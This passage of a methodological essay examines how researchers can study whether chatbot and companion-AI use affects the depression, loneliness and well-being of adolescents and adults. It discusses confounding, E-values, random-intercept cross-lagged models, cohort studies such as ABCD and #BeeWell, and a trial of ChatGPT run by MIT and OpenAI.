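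Vulnerability can also differ between light and heavy users without differing between users and non-users, so comparing users with non-users can miss it. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports on a survey of 952 people. Those who had never used generative AI scored about the same as users on distress from psychosis-like experiences, but people who used it several times a day scored 0.54 SD higher than less frequent users. Heavy use may have contributed to the distress, or distressed people may use AI more.

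### Homework and companionship

Light and heavy users often want different things from a chatbot. In a hypothetical example, 10% of adolescents who use one for homework are depressed, compared with 30% of those who use one for companionship, and neither rate changes with hours of use.

| | 1,000 light users | 1,000 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| For homework | 900, of whom 90 are depressed | 400, of whom 40 are depressed |
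| For companionship | 100, of whom 30 are depressed | 600, of whom 180 are depressed |
| Total depressed | 120 (12%) | 220 (22%) |

An extra hour of use makes no difference to anybody in the table, but a study that recorded only hours would report that heavy users have 1.8 times the risk of depression. Comparing homework users only with each other, and companionship users only with each other, correctly shows no effect of hours. This comparison doesn't explain why companionship users are more depressed. Companionship with a chatbot may be bad for them, or lonely people may seek it out.

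Purposes of use don't divide neatly into safe and risky. Cao and colleagues surveyed Chinese university students and found that companionship was less strongly linked to depressive symptoms (a standardised association of 0.04) than help with writing or programming (0.06), while translation had an association of −0.06. A questionnaire that offered only "homework" and "companionship" would have grouped writing with translation, and their opposite associations would have cancelled out. The survey behind The Jed Foundation's report also found that mental health varied widely among young people with similar levels of AI use. Its frequent users included "Emotionally Entangled Superusers" (9% of the sample) and optimistic "Skill-Builders" (10%).

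Purpose can also change with use. When Stanford researchers surveyed adult users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, more intense use in the first survey predicted more companionship use in the second. If long homework sessions turn into companionship use, that use is partly a result of the dose, and adjusting for it would hide some of the dose's effect. Researchers should therefore ask about purpose at the start of a study and adjust for that answer.

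### The Stanford study of Character.AI

The first of those Stanford surveys, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), provides the most detailed evidence so far on companionship and well-being, though only in adults. It covered 1,131 American users of Character.AI, and the paper is an expanded account of the study whose chat-log donors appeared in the previous section. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", so researchers who ask only for the main purpose could miss most companionship use.

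Participants who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than the others (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), after adjustment for intensity of use, time on the platform, age, gender and relationship status. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the intercept of 4.57 makes sense only if they are in points on the original scale. In that case, 0.48 is probably a little under 0.4 SD.

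More intense use went with *higher* well-being overall. Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each extra SD of intensity. Among companionship users, the slope was flat (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The paper reports a stronger link between companionship and low well-being among intense users because well-being was higher with more intense use only in the other group. The intensity scale also includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots, so it partly measures how much people like them.

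Companionship users who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things did have lower well-being. Each extra SD of this self-disclosure went with well-being 0.30 points lower among companionship users and 0.08 points higher among other users. However, neither this difference between the groups nor the one for intensity was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots.

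People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and disclosed more to them. They also had much lower well-being, so network size is an obvious confounder. In a model that adjusted for network size instead of intensity, the companionship gap fell to only 0.22 points and was barely significant, though some of that drop is due to leaving out intensity. There was no sign that companionship use was better or worse for people with small networks than for anyone else.

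Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being, but the paper's table shows the opposite. For someone whose network was 1 SD smaller than average, each extra SD of intensity was associated with about 0.36 points higher well-being, compared with 0.14 points for someone whose network was 1 SD larger. This doesn't show that isolated people benefit from heavy use, but the data give little support to the university's headline about vulnerable users.

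The study was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people looked for companionship. It didn't adjust for earlier depression, income or treatment. Everyone in it had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters, so the sample excluded non-users and people who tried the app once and hated it. A 14-year-old with two friends might also respond quite differently from a 27-year-old with the same number.

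### Social media, updates and mood

Chatbot use may overlap with social-media use, so researchers could mistake the effects of one for the effects of the other. Perlis and colleagues found zero correlation between how often adults used the two, and adjusting for social media didn't change their results. This is reassuring, but their measure counted only 20% of participants as daily social-media users, which seems far too low. The two could also be correlated among adolescents, because Snapchat and Instagram have built-in chatbots. A girl who spends four hours a day on Snapchat has many more chances to start talking to its chatbot, and any harm from Snapchat would look like harm from AI. Studies of adolescents should record both chatbot and social-media use.

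A chatbot can change during a study. Baseline surveys for the Stanford follow-up ran from September 2024 to September 2025, and the second round ran from August 2025 to May 2026. The researchers had no access to Character.AI's updates, so they couldn't tell which versions their participants had used. If an update makes a chatbot more affectionate, users may talk to it for longer and also feel better or worse. Hours of use and mood would then be correlated even if the extra hours had no effect on mood.

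Social-media companies alter their feeds too, but an update to a language model can change every reply. If all users get the update on the same day, researchers can reduce the confounding by comparing people surveyed in the same week. That comparison is still confounded if subscribers, who are likely to be heavier users, get the new version first. A study should therefore record dates, model versions and subscription status.

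Mood is a harder confounder because it both affects the conversation and is affected by it. A boy who has been dumped writes differently from a boy who wants help with algebra, and he gets different replies. If those replies make him feel worse, he may write something bleaker, which will affect the next reply. By the end of the evening, his mood is partly a cause of the long session and partly a result of it.

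### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No study will measure every confounder on these lists. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed the E-value to judge how much the unmeasured ones matter. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, after accounting for what the study already adjusted for, to explain a result away completely.

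The calculation starts from a limit on how much damage a confounder can do. Suppose it multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most D, and is at most U times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by no more than:

D × U / (D + U − 1)

Setting D and U both equal to E, and the whole expression equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives a quadratic equation whose solution is:

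E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the homework example, the risk ratio is 1.83, so the E-value is about 3.1. Companionship tripled the risk of depression, which is slightly less than 3.1, but it was six times as common among heavy users. A confounder's link to either the outcome or the exposure can be weaker than the E-value if its other link is strong enough.

Perlis and colleagues found that adults who used AI at least daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. The E-value formula needs a risk ratio, and depression was too common in the sample (about 26%) for the odds ratio to approximate it. In *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding in observational studies using E-values*, Linden, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) recommend taking the square root of the odds ratio when the outcome affects between 15% and 85% of people. The square root of 1.29 is 1.14,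 which gives an E-value of about 1.5. The lower end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 1.15, gives an E-value of about 1.35.

The square root only approximates the risk ratio, and Leppälä calls it "convenient but wrong". We don't need it here because we know that 25.9% of the less frequent users had at least moderate depression. Multiplying their odds by 1.29 gives a risk of 31.1%, a risk ratio of 1.20 and an E-value of 1.7, which is low, as is the E-value from the square root.

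An earlier diagnosis of depression, which the survey didn't record, could easily be strong enough to explain the whole association, even if AI affected no one. Suppose 65% of people with an earlier diagnosis are depressed now, compared with 16% of everyone else. If 20% of the less frequent users and 31% of the daily users had such a diagnosis, then 26% of the less frequent users and 31% of the daily users would be depressed now. In the RAND survey, the assumed figures gave a similar imbalance in who had seen a physician (29% compared with 18%), although that was among young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice.

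A low E-value doesn't show that confounding produced the result. Other errors, such as depressed people overestimating their use, are possible even when the E-value is high. The same E-value, such as 2, is also more convincing after adjustment for earlier depression, loneliness and treatment than after adjustment for age and sex. Even so, reporting an E-value is better than the usual practice of not discussing unmeasured confounding. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) cite a sample of 69 papers without E-values, of which 52 didn't discuss it at all.

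### When adjustment removes part of the effect

Adjusting for every confounder listed above could be a mistake, because sleep may be a mediator, meaning a step between chatbot use and depression. Adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect. Twenge and colleagues raised the same objection to adjusting for closeness to parents.

In the Stanford follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) resurveyed 439 of 1,182 adult Character.AI users after about a year. People who used chatbots more intensely at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The overall association between intensity and well-being was about −0.08. It shrank to −0.06 and was no longer statistically significant when the model included in-person time.

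If chatbots took the place of friends, −0.08 is the better estimate, and adjusting for in-person time is a mistake. If participants lost touch with their friends first and then turned to chatbots, in-person time is a confounder and −0.06 is better. The study measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with chatbot use, so we can't tell which happened. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation and write in their abstract that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links. By their own figures, it explained about a quarter of this link, which remained at −0.06 but was no longer statistically significant.

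The safest rule is to adjust for sleep, friendships and family conflict as they were before the adolescent began using chatbots, or at least before the period under study. Researchers can do this easily in a new cohort, but it is nearly impossible with a single survey.

### Siblings, negative controls and weights

Comparing siblings controls for the confounders they share, even unmeasured ones. If one sister talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a day and the other doesn't, their parents' income can't explain a difference in their moods. Identical twins also share their genes. *Predictive Association of Smoking with Depressive Symptoms* followed adolescent twins from age 14 to 17. The association between smoking and later depressive symptoms nearly vanished within identical pairs but was stronger within non-identical ones, which suggests that much of the association came from shared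 genes.

Sibling comparisons can't control for whatever made one sister lonely and the other not. They are also more sensitive to errors in measuring use. Suppose random error in self-reports halves the slope in an ordinary study, and siblings' reported hours correlate at 0.3. Because siblings are alike, the true differences between them are small, but the errors are no smaller. The slope within pairs shrinks to (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 29% of its true size. An association that weakens between siblings may therefore reflect measurement error rather than confounding, so these studies need usage logs even more than others do.

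Negative controls test for confounding without removing it. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes them as pairs of exposures and outcomes with no known causal link, so an association between the two suggests bias. Chatbot research has an unusually good negative control because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Talking to it at 16 in 2026 can't have affected a child's depression score at 11 in 2021. If heavy users already had higher scores in 2021, they differed from other children before ChatGPT was released. Equal scores would be encouraging, but they wouldn't rule out a depression that began at 14 and led to heavy use at 15.

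Researchers standardly use weighting to adjust for mood that changes with use. Suppose 80 of 100 adolescents have a long chat on a bad day, but only 20 of 100 do on a good day. Each person gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the dose they took, given their mood beforehand. On the bad day, each of the 80 long chats counts as 1.25 and each of the 20 short ones as 5, so both groups add up to 100. The groups also add up to 100 each on the good day. After weighting, mood no longer predicts chat length, so it can't confound the comparison.

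Weighting has an advantage over ordinary adjustment when the study covers several days. Monday's chat may affect a teenager's mood on Tuesday, which may in turn affect how long they chat that day. Adjusting for Tuesday's mood removes the part of Monday's effect that passes through it, but ignoring it confounds the estimate of Tuesday's effect. Weighting balances Tuesday's mood between long and short chats that day without holding it constant, so the result still includes that part of Monday's effect.

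Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used weighting in a simpler setting. Their *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* analysed survey data from American adults as if they came from a randomised trial, comparing people who used AI at least several times a week with the rest. At follow-up, the change in depression scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among the others, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. This excludes a harmful effect as large as the gaps of 0.86 and 1.08 points in the group's cross-sectional survey, although that survey defined frequent use as daily use. Only 16% of participants returned for the follow-up, and the study can't exclude harm to a vulnerable minority.

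Weighting works only for confounders that researchers have measured, and only if people in every mood vary across the full range of chatbot use. If all adolescents in serious distress talk to their chatbot for hours, there are no short chats from distressed adolescents to give extra weight to. Researchers also have to measure mood at the right time. A daily questionnaire would record a boy's mood after a breakup that morning, but not his mood at 11 pm, after 60 messages, when he decides whether to keep going.

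## Following the same adolescents over time

Cohort studies can show whether heavy use came before low mood or after it, but that is only part of establishing a cause.

### Measuring use before the outcome

*Associations Between Time Spent Using Social Media and Internalizing and Externalizing Problems* (Riehm et al., 2019) used three yearly interviews with 6,595 American adolescents, aged 12 to 15 at the first. It compared their social media use at the second interview with their mental health problems at the third. Before adjustment, the risk of having only internalising problems, such as depression and anxiety, rose with each higher category of daily use. Compared with adolescents who used no social media, those who used it for up to 30 minutes a day had a relative risk ratio of 1.30, and those who used it for more than six hours had one of 2.83. (A relative risk ratio works like an odds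 ratio, but for outcomes with more than two categories.) After adjustment, the ratio for the heaviest users fell to 1.78, and only use above three hours a day was still significantly associated with these problems.

Problems that began after the second interview can't have caused the use reported in it. But a girl who became depressed at 12 might go online more at 13 and still be depressed at 14. Adjusting for earlier depression accounts for part of this, but not for a depression that was still developing, or for a father's drinking that affected both her use at 13 and her mood at 14. The third interview asked about problems at any time in the past year, so some may have begun around the time of the second interview.

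### The cross-lagged model

Many researchers test both directions at once with a cross-lagged panel model. It has two equations:

Dₜ = a₀ + a₁Dₜ₋₁ + a₂Uₜ₋₁ + error

Uₜ = b₀ + b₁Uₜ₋₁ + b₂Dₜ₋₁ + error

D is the depression score, U is use, t is the current wave of the study and t−1 is the previous one. The coefficient a₂ is positive if, between two adolescents who were equally depressed last year, the heavier user tends to be more depressed this year. The coefficient b₂ is positive if, between two equally heavy users, the more depressed one tends to use more a year later.

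This model can give the wrong answer when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose that chatbot use and depression don't affect each other, but that lonelier adolescents use chatbots more and feel worse in every wave. Use and depression then have the same correlation, r, whichever waves we compare. If depression scores correlate at s from one wave to the next, the usual formula for a regression with two predictors gives:

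a₂ = r(1 − s) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.2 and s = 0.6, a₂ is 0.08 SD per SD of use, although the true effect is zero. Researchers often call a cross-lagged coefficient of 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large, because these are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in published psychology studies. By this standard, the spurious estimate would count as a medium effect.

### One girl, four waves

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with lasting differences by splitting each measurement into three parts:

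Uₜ = average use in wave t + the person's lasting difference from the average + uₜ

Dₜ = average score in wave t + the person's lasting difference from the average + dₜ

Only the last parts, which show how far people are from their own usual level, go into the cross-lagged equations:

dₜ = a₁dₜ₋₁ + a₂uₜ₋₁ + error

uₜ = b₁uₜ₋₁ + b₂dₜ₋₁ + error

Now a₂ is a within-person effect, meaning it measures what follows when someone uses more than they usually do. The model needs at least three waves because two are not enough to tell a lasting difference from a temporary one.

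Maya is a hypothetical adolescent in a four-wave study. At every wave, the average participant uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day and has a depression score of 5.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's minutes per day | 50 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Difference from her own average (60) | −10 | −10 | +20 | 0 |
| Maya's depression score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference from her own average (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

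Suppose the ordinary model estimates that, on average, 60% of a person's distance from the mean score remains a year later. Maya is 5 points above the mean, so the model predicts that she will score 8 in the next wave, 3 points above the mean. But she scores 10 in every wave. Her chatbot use is also above average, so if the study contains many adolescents like her, the model will attribute the extra 2 points to that use.

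In the random-intercept model, Maya's data are evidence against harm because she used the chatbot for 20 minutes more than usual in wave 3 and her score didn't change in wave 4.

The newer model removes confounding by anything with a constant effect, such as genes or a permanently unhappy home, even if nobody measured it. Its estimates can still be confounded by things that change. If Maya's parents had separated in wave 3, the separation might have made her use the chatbot more that year and feel worse the next.

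It can also remove real harm. If an hour a day with a chatbot has kept Maya's score at 10 instead of 5 since before the study began, those 5 points are part of her lasting difference and don't count towards a₂. A null result from this model therefore means that *changes* in use don't predict later changes in mood, and it is only weak evidence about adolescents whose heavy use never varies.

### Three analyses of one American cohort

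The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study enrolled nearly 12,000 American children aged 9 or 10 between 2016 and 2018. Caregivers report the children's symptoms. Researchers have analysed the data in several ways and got different results.

Nagata, Al-Shoaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Screen time and mental health*, related screen time at the start to symptoms over the next two years in 9,538 children, adjusting for initial symptoms. Each extra hour a day was associated with a depression score 0.10 points higher, on a scale that starts at 50, so ten extra hours a day predicted a difference of one point. The children averaged four hours of screen time a day but only about six minutes of social media, so the study is mostly about television, videos and games.

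In *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use*, Parker, Harton and colleagues (2025) grouped 9,474 of the children by how their use changed over four waves. Those whose social media use rose gradually to about an hour a day were no more depressed at the end than those who stayed under an hour a week, and were slightly less anxious. The three groups that reached roughly 19 to 25 hours a week scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher for depression.

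These results suggest a threshold, but they are weaker evidence of causation than one might expect from four waves of data. Parker and colleagues measured symptoms in the last of the waves they used to form the groups and didn't adjust for earlier symptoms, so some heavy users may have been depressed before their use increased.

The third analysis, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025), used the random-intercept model. It found no association between children's usual levels of social media use and depression (a correlation of −0.01). But when children used social media more than was usual for them in the second wave, they had more depressive symptoms in the third (0.07 SD; 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12). The estimate from the third wave to the fourth was 0.09 SD (0.04 to 0.14). The estimate from the first to the second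 was 0.03 SD and not significant. Depressive symptoms didn't predict later social media use.

This is some of the best evidence that heavier social media use comes before depressive symptoms rather than after them. The effect is small, since 0.09 SD is at most about 0.2 points on a scale where the children averaged 1.7. It may also have other explanations. Average use rose tenfold during the study, from 0.12 to 1.21 hours a day, and the model assumes that part of each child's distance from the average stays the same. Children who reach puberty early may take up social media sooner and become depressed sooner. They would be below their usual level on both measures in the early waves and above it in the later ones, so an effect could appear even if social media had no influence on depressive symptoms.

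The data have two further problems. Children reported their use in categories in the first two waves and in hours in the last two, so the researchers had to transform the answers to make them comparable. The pandemic also began during the third wave. Nagata and colleagues adjusted for the pandemic in their 2024 paper, but the 2025 paper doesn't list it among the covariates.

### The Manchester cohort

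A larger English study with the same type of model found no effect. *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) analysed three yearly waves of #BeeWell, a survey of schools in Greater Manchester. The 25,629 pupils reported their own symptoms, and their average age was 12 years and 7 months in the first wave, in autumn 2021.

Girls who usually spent more time on social media than other girls also usually had more symptoms (a correlation of 0.27). The correlation was weaker for boys (0.12). But using social media more than usual one year didn't predict more symptoms the next. For girls, each extra hour a day predicted a change of −0.001 points in the symptom score (confidence interval −0.009 to 0.006). The score had an SD of about 0.43, so the interval excludes a harmful effect larger than about 0.014 SD per hour. Symptoms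 didn't predict later social media use either.

Symptoms did predict later gaming. Boys who felt worse than usual in the second wave played less in the third (−0.10 SD). Cheng and colleagues suggest that depressed boys lose interest in things they used to enjoy, or that worried parents restrict their gaming. Reverse causation can hide harm as well as create a false appearance of it. If depressed teenagers lose interest in chatbots too, heavy users will look healthier than they otherwise would.

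### Why the cohorts disagree

Two other within-person studies had different results. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, found effects that were "small at best", went in both directions and depended on gender and the analysis. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents over five waves and found that depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use, but that use did not predict later symptoms.

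The table gives standardised coefficients where available. Those for Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski come from Orben's 2020 presentation, *Using longitudinal data to explore young peoples social media use*. Their outcome is life satisfaction, so harm would appear as a negative coefficient.

| Study | Participants | Who reported symptoms or satisfaction | Use predicting later outcome | Outcome predicting later use |
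|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagata and colleagues (2025) | Americans, 9 or 10 at the start | Caregivers | 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Cheng and colleagues | English pupils, about 12½ at the start | Pupils | −0.01 (girls), −0.03 and 0.00 (boys) | 0.01 (girls), 0.02 to 0.03 (boys) |
| Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski | British adolescents | Adolescents | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Puukko and colleagues | Finns aged 13 to 19 | Adolescents | No evidence of an effect | Small increase |

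The choice of model explains some disagreements between cohort studies, including those among the ABCD analyses. Nagata and colleagues tried the ordinary cross-lagged model in 2025 and found it fitted their data much worse than the random-intercept model. But the choice of model can't explain why ABCD and #BeeWell differ, because both results come from random-intercept models with yearly waves.

Who reports the symptoms could matter more. When adolescents report both their use and their mood, unhappy ones may overestimate their use, which would help explain why usual use and usual symptoms were correlated in #BeeWell but not in ABCD. Caregivers may also miss a lot of distress. Neither possibility easily explains why only the caregivers' reports showed an effect a year later. Perhaps some parents become more watchful when their child is on the phone a lot, and notice more symptoms as a result.

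Even within a single cohort, the result can also depend on how use is measured. Nagata and colleagues describe a Dutch study that used the random-intercept model and found that problematic social media use predicted worse mental health a year later, but intensity of use didn't. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, a 2026 paper on early adolescents, reports in its full title that emotional reactions to comparisons with others predicted increases in depressive symptoms, but social media use did not.

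Researchers who find the same effect may interpret it differently. Nagata and colleagues call 0.07 and 0.09 medium effects, following the percentiles above. Cheng and colleagues use those percentiles for context but regard anything below 0.10 as probably not meaningful, because unrelated variables often correlate at about that level in large studies.

The confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.14 in ABCD implies a standard error of about 0.026. To detect an effect of 0.05 with 80% power, the standard error has to be 0.05/2.8 = 0.018. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a chatbot study like ABCD would need about 24,000 adolescents. Better measures of use, such as logs, would lower that number.

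### Ages at which adolescents may be more sensitive

An effect could also exist only at some ages. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski, Blakemore and Kievit analysed repeated surveys of 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later in girls aged 11 to 13, in boys aged 14 and 15, and in both sexes at 19. The younger ages roughly match when girls and boys go through puberty, and many people leave home at 19.

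The ABCD result fits this pattern fairly well, since its effects appeared as the children approached 12 and 13, but the #BeeWell result fits it badly. The #BeeWell girls were about 12½ in the first wave, inside the supposed window for girls, and the boys were about 13½ in the second, shortly before the one for boys. Neither group showed an effect a year later. The difference in outcomes may explain this mismatch, since a girl can become less satisfied with her life without becoming anxious or depressed. But testing a dozen ages separately in each sex also creates many opportunities for a window to appear by chance.

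Researchers shouldn't assume that adolescents are most sensitive to chatbots at the same ages as they are to social media. A harm that comes from comparing oneself with prettier classmates may peak at 12, while a harm from romantic role-play might peak later. If an effect of 0.10 SD existed only at ages 11, 12 and 13, averaging over ages 11 to 17 would give about 0.04 SD. To look for such differences, researchers should choose the ages in advance and recruit enough adolescents at each age to analyse it separately.

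### What the first chatbot cohorts found

In a September 2026 review, Nagata and colleagues called longitudinal evidence on generative AI among adolescents "especially limited". The study they describe on depression and anxiety is *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn of 2022. Of the original 5,057 participants, 3,843 took part both times, and their average age was about 13.

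Adolescents who were more depressed or anxious scored higher on AI dependence about half a year later (0.104 SD for depression and 0.078 for anxiety). Dependence didn't significantly predict later depression or anxiety (0.018 for both). For depression, the p-value of 0.188 implies a confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, which excludes a medium-sized effect by the usual benchmarks. The share of adolescents above the researchers' cut-off for dependence rose from 17% to 24% between the waves.

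Depressed adolescents were also more likely to later use AI to escape problems and to avoid being alone, and less likely to use it for entertainment or information. This supports the idea that distress changes what a teenager wants from AI. However, the escape and social motives explained little of the link between depression and dependence, with indirect effects of 0.008 and 0.005, respectively, compared with 0.104 for the whole link.

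The study is weak evidence about today's chatbots, mainly because its first wave took place before ChatGPT's release. The questionnaire's definition of AI covered voice assistants such as Siri, service robots and chatbots. (The version printed in the paper also mentions ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, neither of which existed during the first wave, so the wording must have changed.) In early 2022 the adolescents probably depended mostly on voice assistants, which couldn't hold a three-hour conversation about their parents.

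Huang and colleagues had only two waves of data, so they had to use the ordinary cross-lagged model, and lasting differences between adolescents may have affected the results. The formula above shows that these differences can make the effect on the less stable measure look stronger. Suppose dependence and depression don't affect each other but correlate at 0.15 because of lasting traits. If dependence scores correlate at only 0.3 from one wave to the next and depression scores at 0.7, depression will seem to predict dependence with a coefficient of 0.11, while the reverse coefficient will be 0.05. The gap in the Chinese data is bigger than this, so stability probably doesn't explain all of it, but the conclusion that depression comes first is less secure than it looks.

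Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present. That was a fair reading of their data in 2022, but it is not evidence that companion chatbots are safe for adolescents in 2026.

Newer studies of AI dependence don't all measure the same thing. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* defines it as excessive reliance on AI for cognitive tasks and measures reliance on AI in academic work, whereas the Chinese questionnaire covered failed attempts to cut down and anxiety without AI. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, a three-wave study, distinguishes frequent use, which may simply help students learn, from a need for AI's reassurance. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and one who can't sleep without talking to it could both count as dependent, but there is little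 reason to expect both to be harmed in the same way.

### A year of chatbot use in adults

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when loneliness was measured by a single question about emotional isolation. It didn't significantly predict a decline on a broader scale of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

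One explanation is that chatbots leave people feeling more alone without changing how many friends they have or how much they feel part of a community. Another is that the broader scale, which Folk and Dunn describe as more stable, has less change for chatbot use to predict. A single question is more affected by passing moods, so it may respond sooner, but it is also more prone to chance results.

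Testing two measures in two directions takes at least four tests. If there were no real effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 19%, and of two or more, about 1%. It is therefore unlikely that both findings are flukes, unless Folk and Dunn also tried many other analyses. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. If both findings hold, they suggest a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier, but the evidence for each half of the loop comes from a different measure. A repeat of the study should specify one main measure in advance and include adolescents, who may be replacing friendships that they are only beginning to learn how to make.

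### How far apart the waves should be

Nearly all the screen cohorts used yearly waves, largely because yearly surveys are practical. A year between surveys is much too long to detect some harms. Suppose a late-night session with a chatbot raises a girl's depression score by 1 point, and half of the remaining increase fades each day. After a week, less than 0.01 points would remain, so a survey a year later would not detect the effect.

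If she has such a session every night, her score stays about 2 points higher (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) for as long as the habit lasts. A yearly survey could detect this, but only as an association between use and mood in the same wave, which doesn't show whether use affects mood or mood affects use. For example, in the first wave of #BeeWell, girls who used social media more than was usual for them also had more symptoms than usual (a correlation of 0.20), although the correlation had dropped to 0.04 by the third wave. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that surveys 12 months apart can miss effects that unfold over minutes or hours.

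Short studies can miss harms that build up slowly. If each day of heavy use adds 0.01 points that don't fade, a year of daily heavy use would add 3.65 points, but a two-week diary study would have to detect a change of only 0.14.

Even for a single process, the estimated effect depends on the interval. In this invented example, depression keeps 90% of any deviation from one month to the next, chatbot use keeps 80%, and each SD of extra use adds 0.05 SD of depression a month later. The cross-lagged coefficient after k months is then:

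0.05 × (0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ) / (0.9 − 0.8)

| Time between waves | Cross-lagged coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 0.13 |
| 1 year | 0.11 |
| 2 years | 0.04 |

At first the effect grows because the extra use continues and each month of it adds a little harm. Later both the use and the harm fade. Four studies run at these intervals could therefore produce coefficients ranging from small to large, all of them correct. A meta-analysis should not average such coefficients without accounting for the intervals.

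The interval should therefore follow from the suspected harm. These suggestions are rough, because estimates of how quickly chatbot harms develop are still lacking.

| Suspected harm | When to measure the outcome |
|---|---|
| Lost sleep, or low mood after a long session | Daily or several times a day, for about two weeks |
| Growing dependence, or less time with friends | Every one to three months, for at least a year |
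| Poorer social skills, or a first episode of depression | Every six to twelve months, for several years |

Researchers who suspect more than one of these could combine them by asking adolescents about sleep and mood every day for two weeks and repeating this every six months. Logs make this design easier to use for chatbots than it was for social media. If the logs record use continuously, researchers can calculate the dose over the past night, month or year, and only have to choose when to ask about the outcome.

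Daily studies also let researchers test whether the content of use matters more than the time spent. Cheng and colleagues describe a daily study of social media and suicidal thoughts in adolescents. Time spent had no significant effect, but adolescents were more likely to have suicidal thoughts on days when they had more bad experiences online than usual, and less likely on days with more good ones. In a chatbot study, researchers could read what the chatbot wrote on those days in the transcripts, instead of relying on a distressed teenager to remember it.

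The main drawback is the effort required of participants. A 14-year-old may answer questions about mood every evening for two weeks but probably not for two years, and may skip the worst evenings. If long conversations with a chatbot happen mostly on those evenings, the missing answers will make chatbot use look safer than it is. Researchers can partly test for this by checking the logs for heavier chatbot use on days when adolescents didn't reply.

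## Experiments that assign chatbot use

Random assignment addresses the confounding that cohort studies can't rule out. Several research groups have run randomised trials of chatbot use, all with adults. None assigned people to spend different amounts of time with the same chatbot.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining one of three modes with one of three types of conversation. The modes were text, a formal and efficient voice, and an engaging voice that expressed feelings. The conversations were about anything the participant liked, a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily non-personal topic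 (such as how historical events shaped technology).

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with friends and family, but the time of year could explain both. The researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people they enrolled, leaving out those who missed too many days or surveys, sent too few messages or used the wrong mode. If one mode discouraged certain kinds of people from using it, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

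The paper reports that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. The largest difference was in emotional dependence, which was 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale with the engaging voice than with text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

Most of these differences are probably not statistically significant. The results table lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis counted each participant five times, once per survey. That would make the standard errors too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. With the larger errors, only the lower dependence and lower problematic use in the engaging-voice group remain significant, and only before correcting for multiple tests. In the paper's other model, which accounts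 for repeated surveys of the same person, no difference between the groups is significant.

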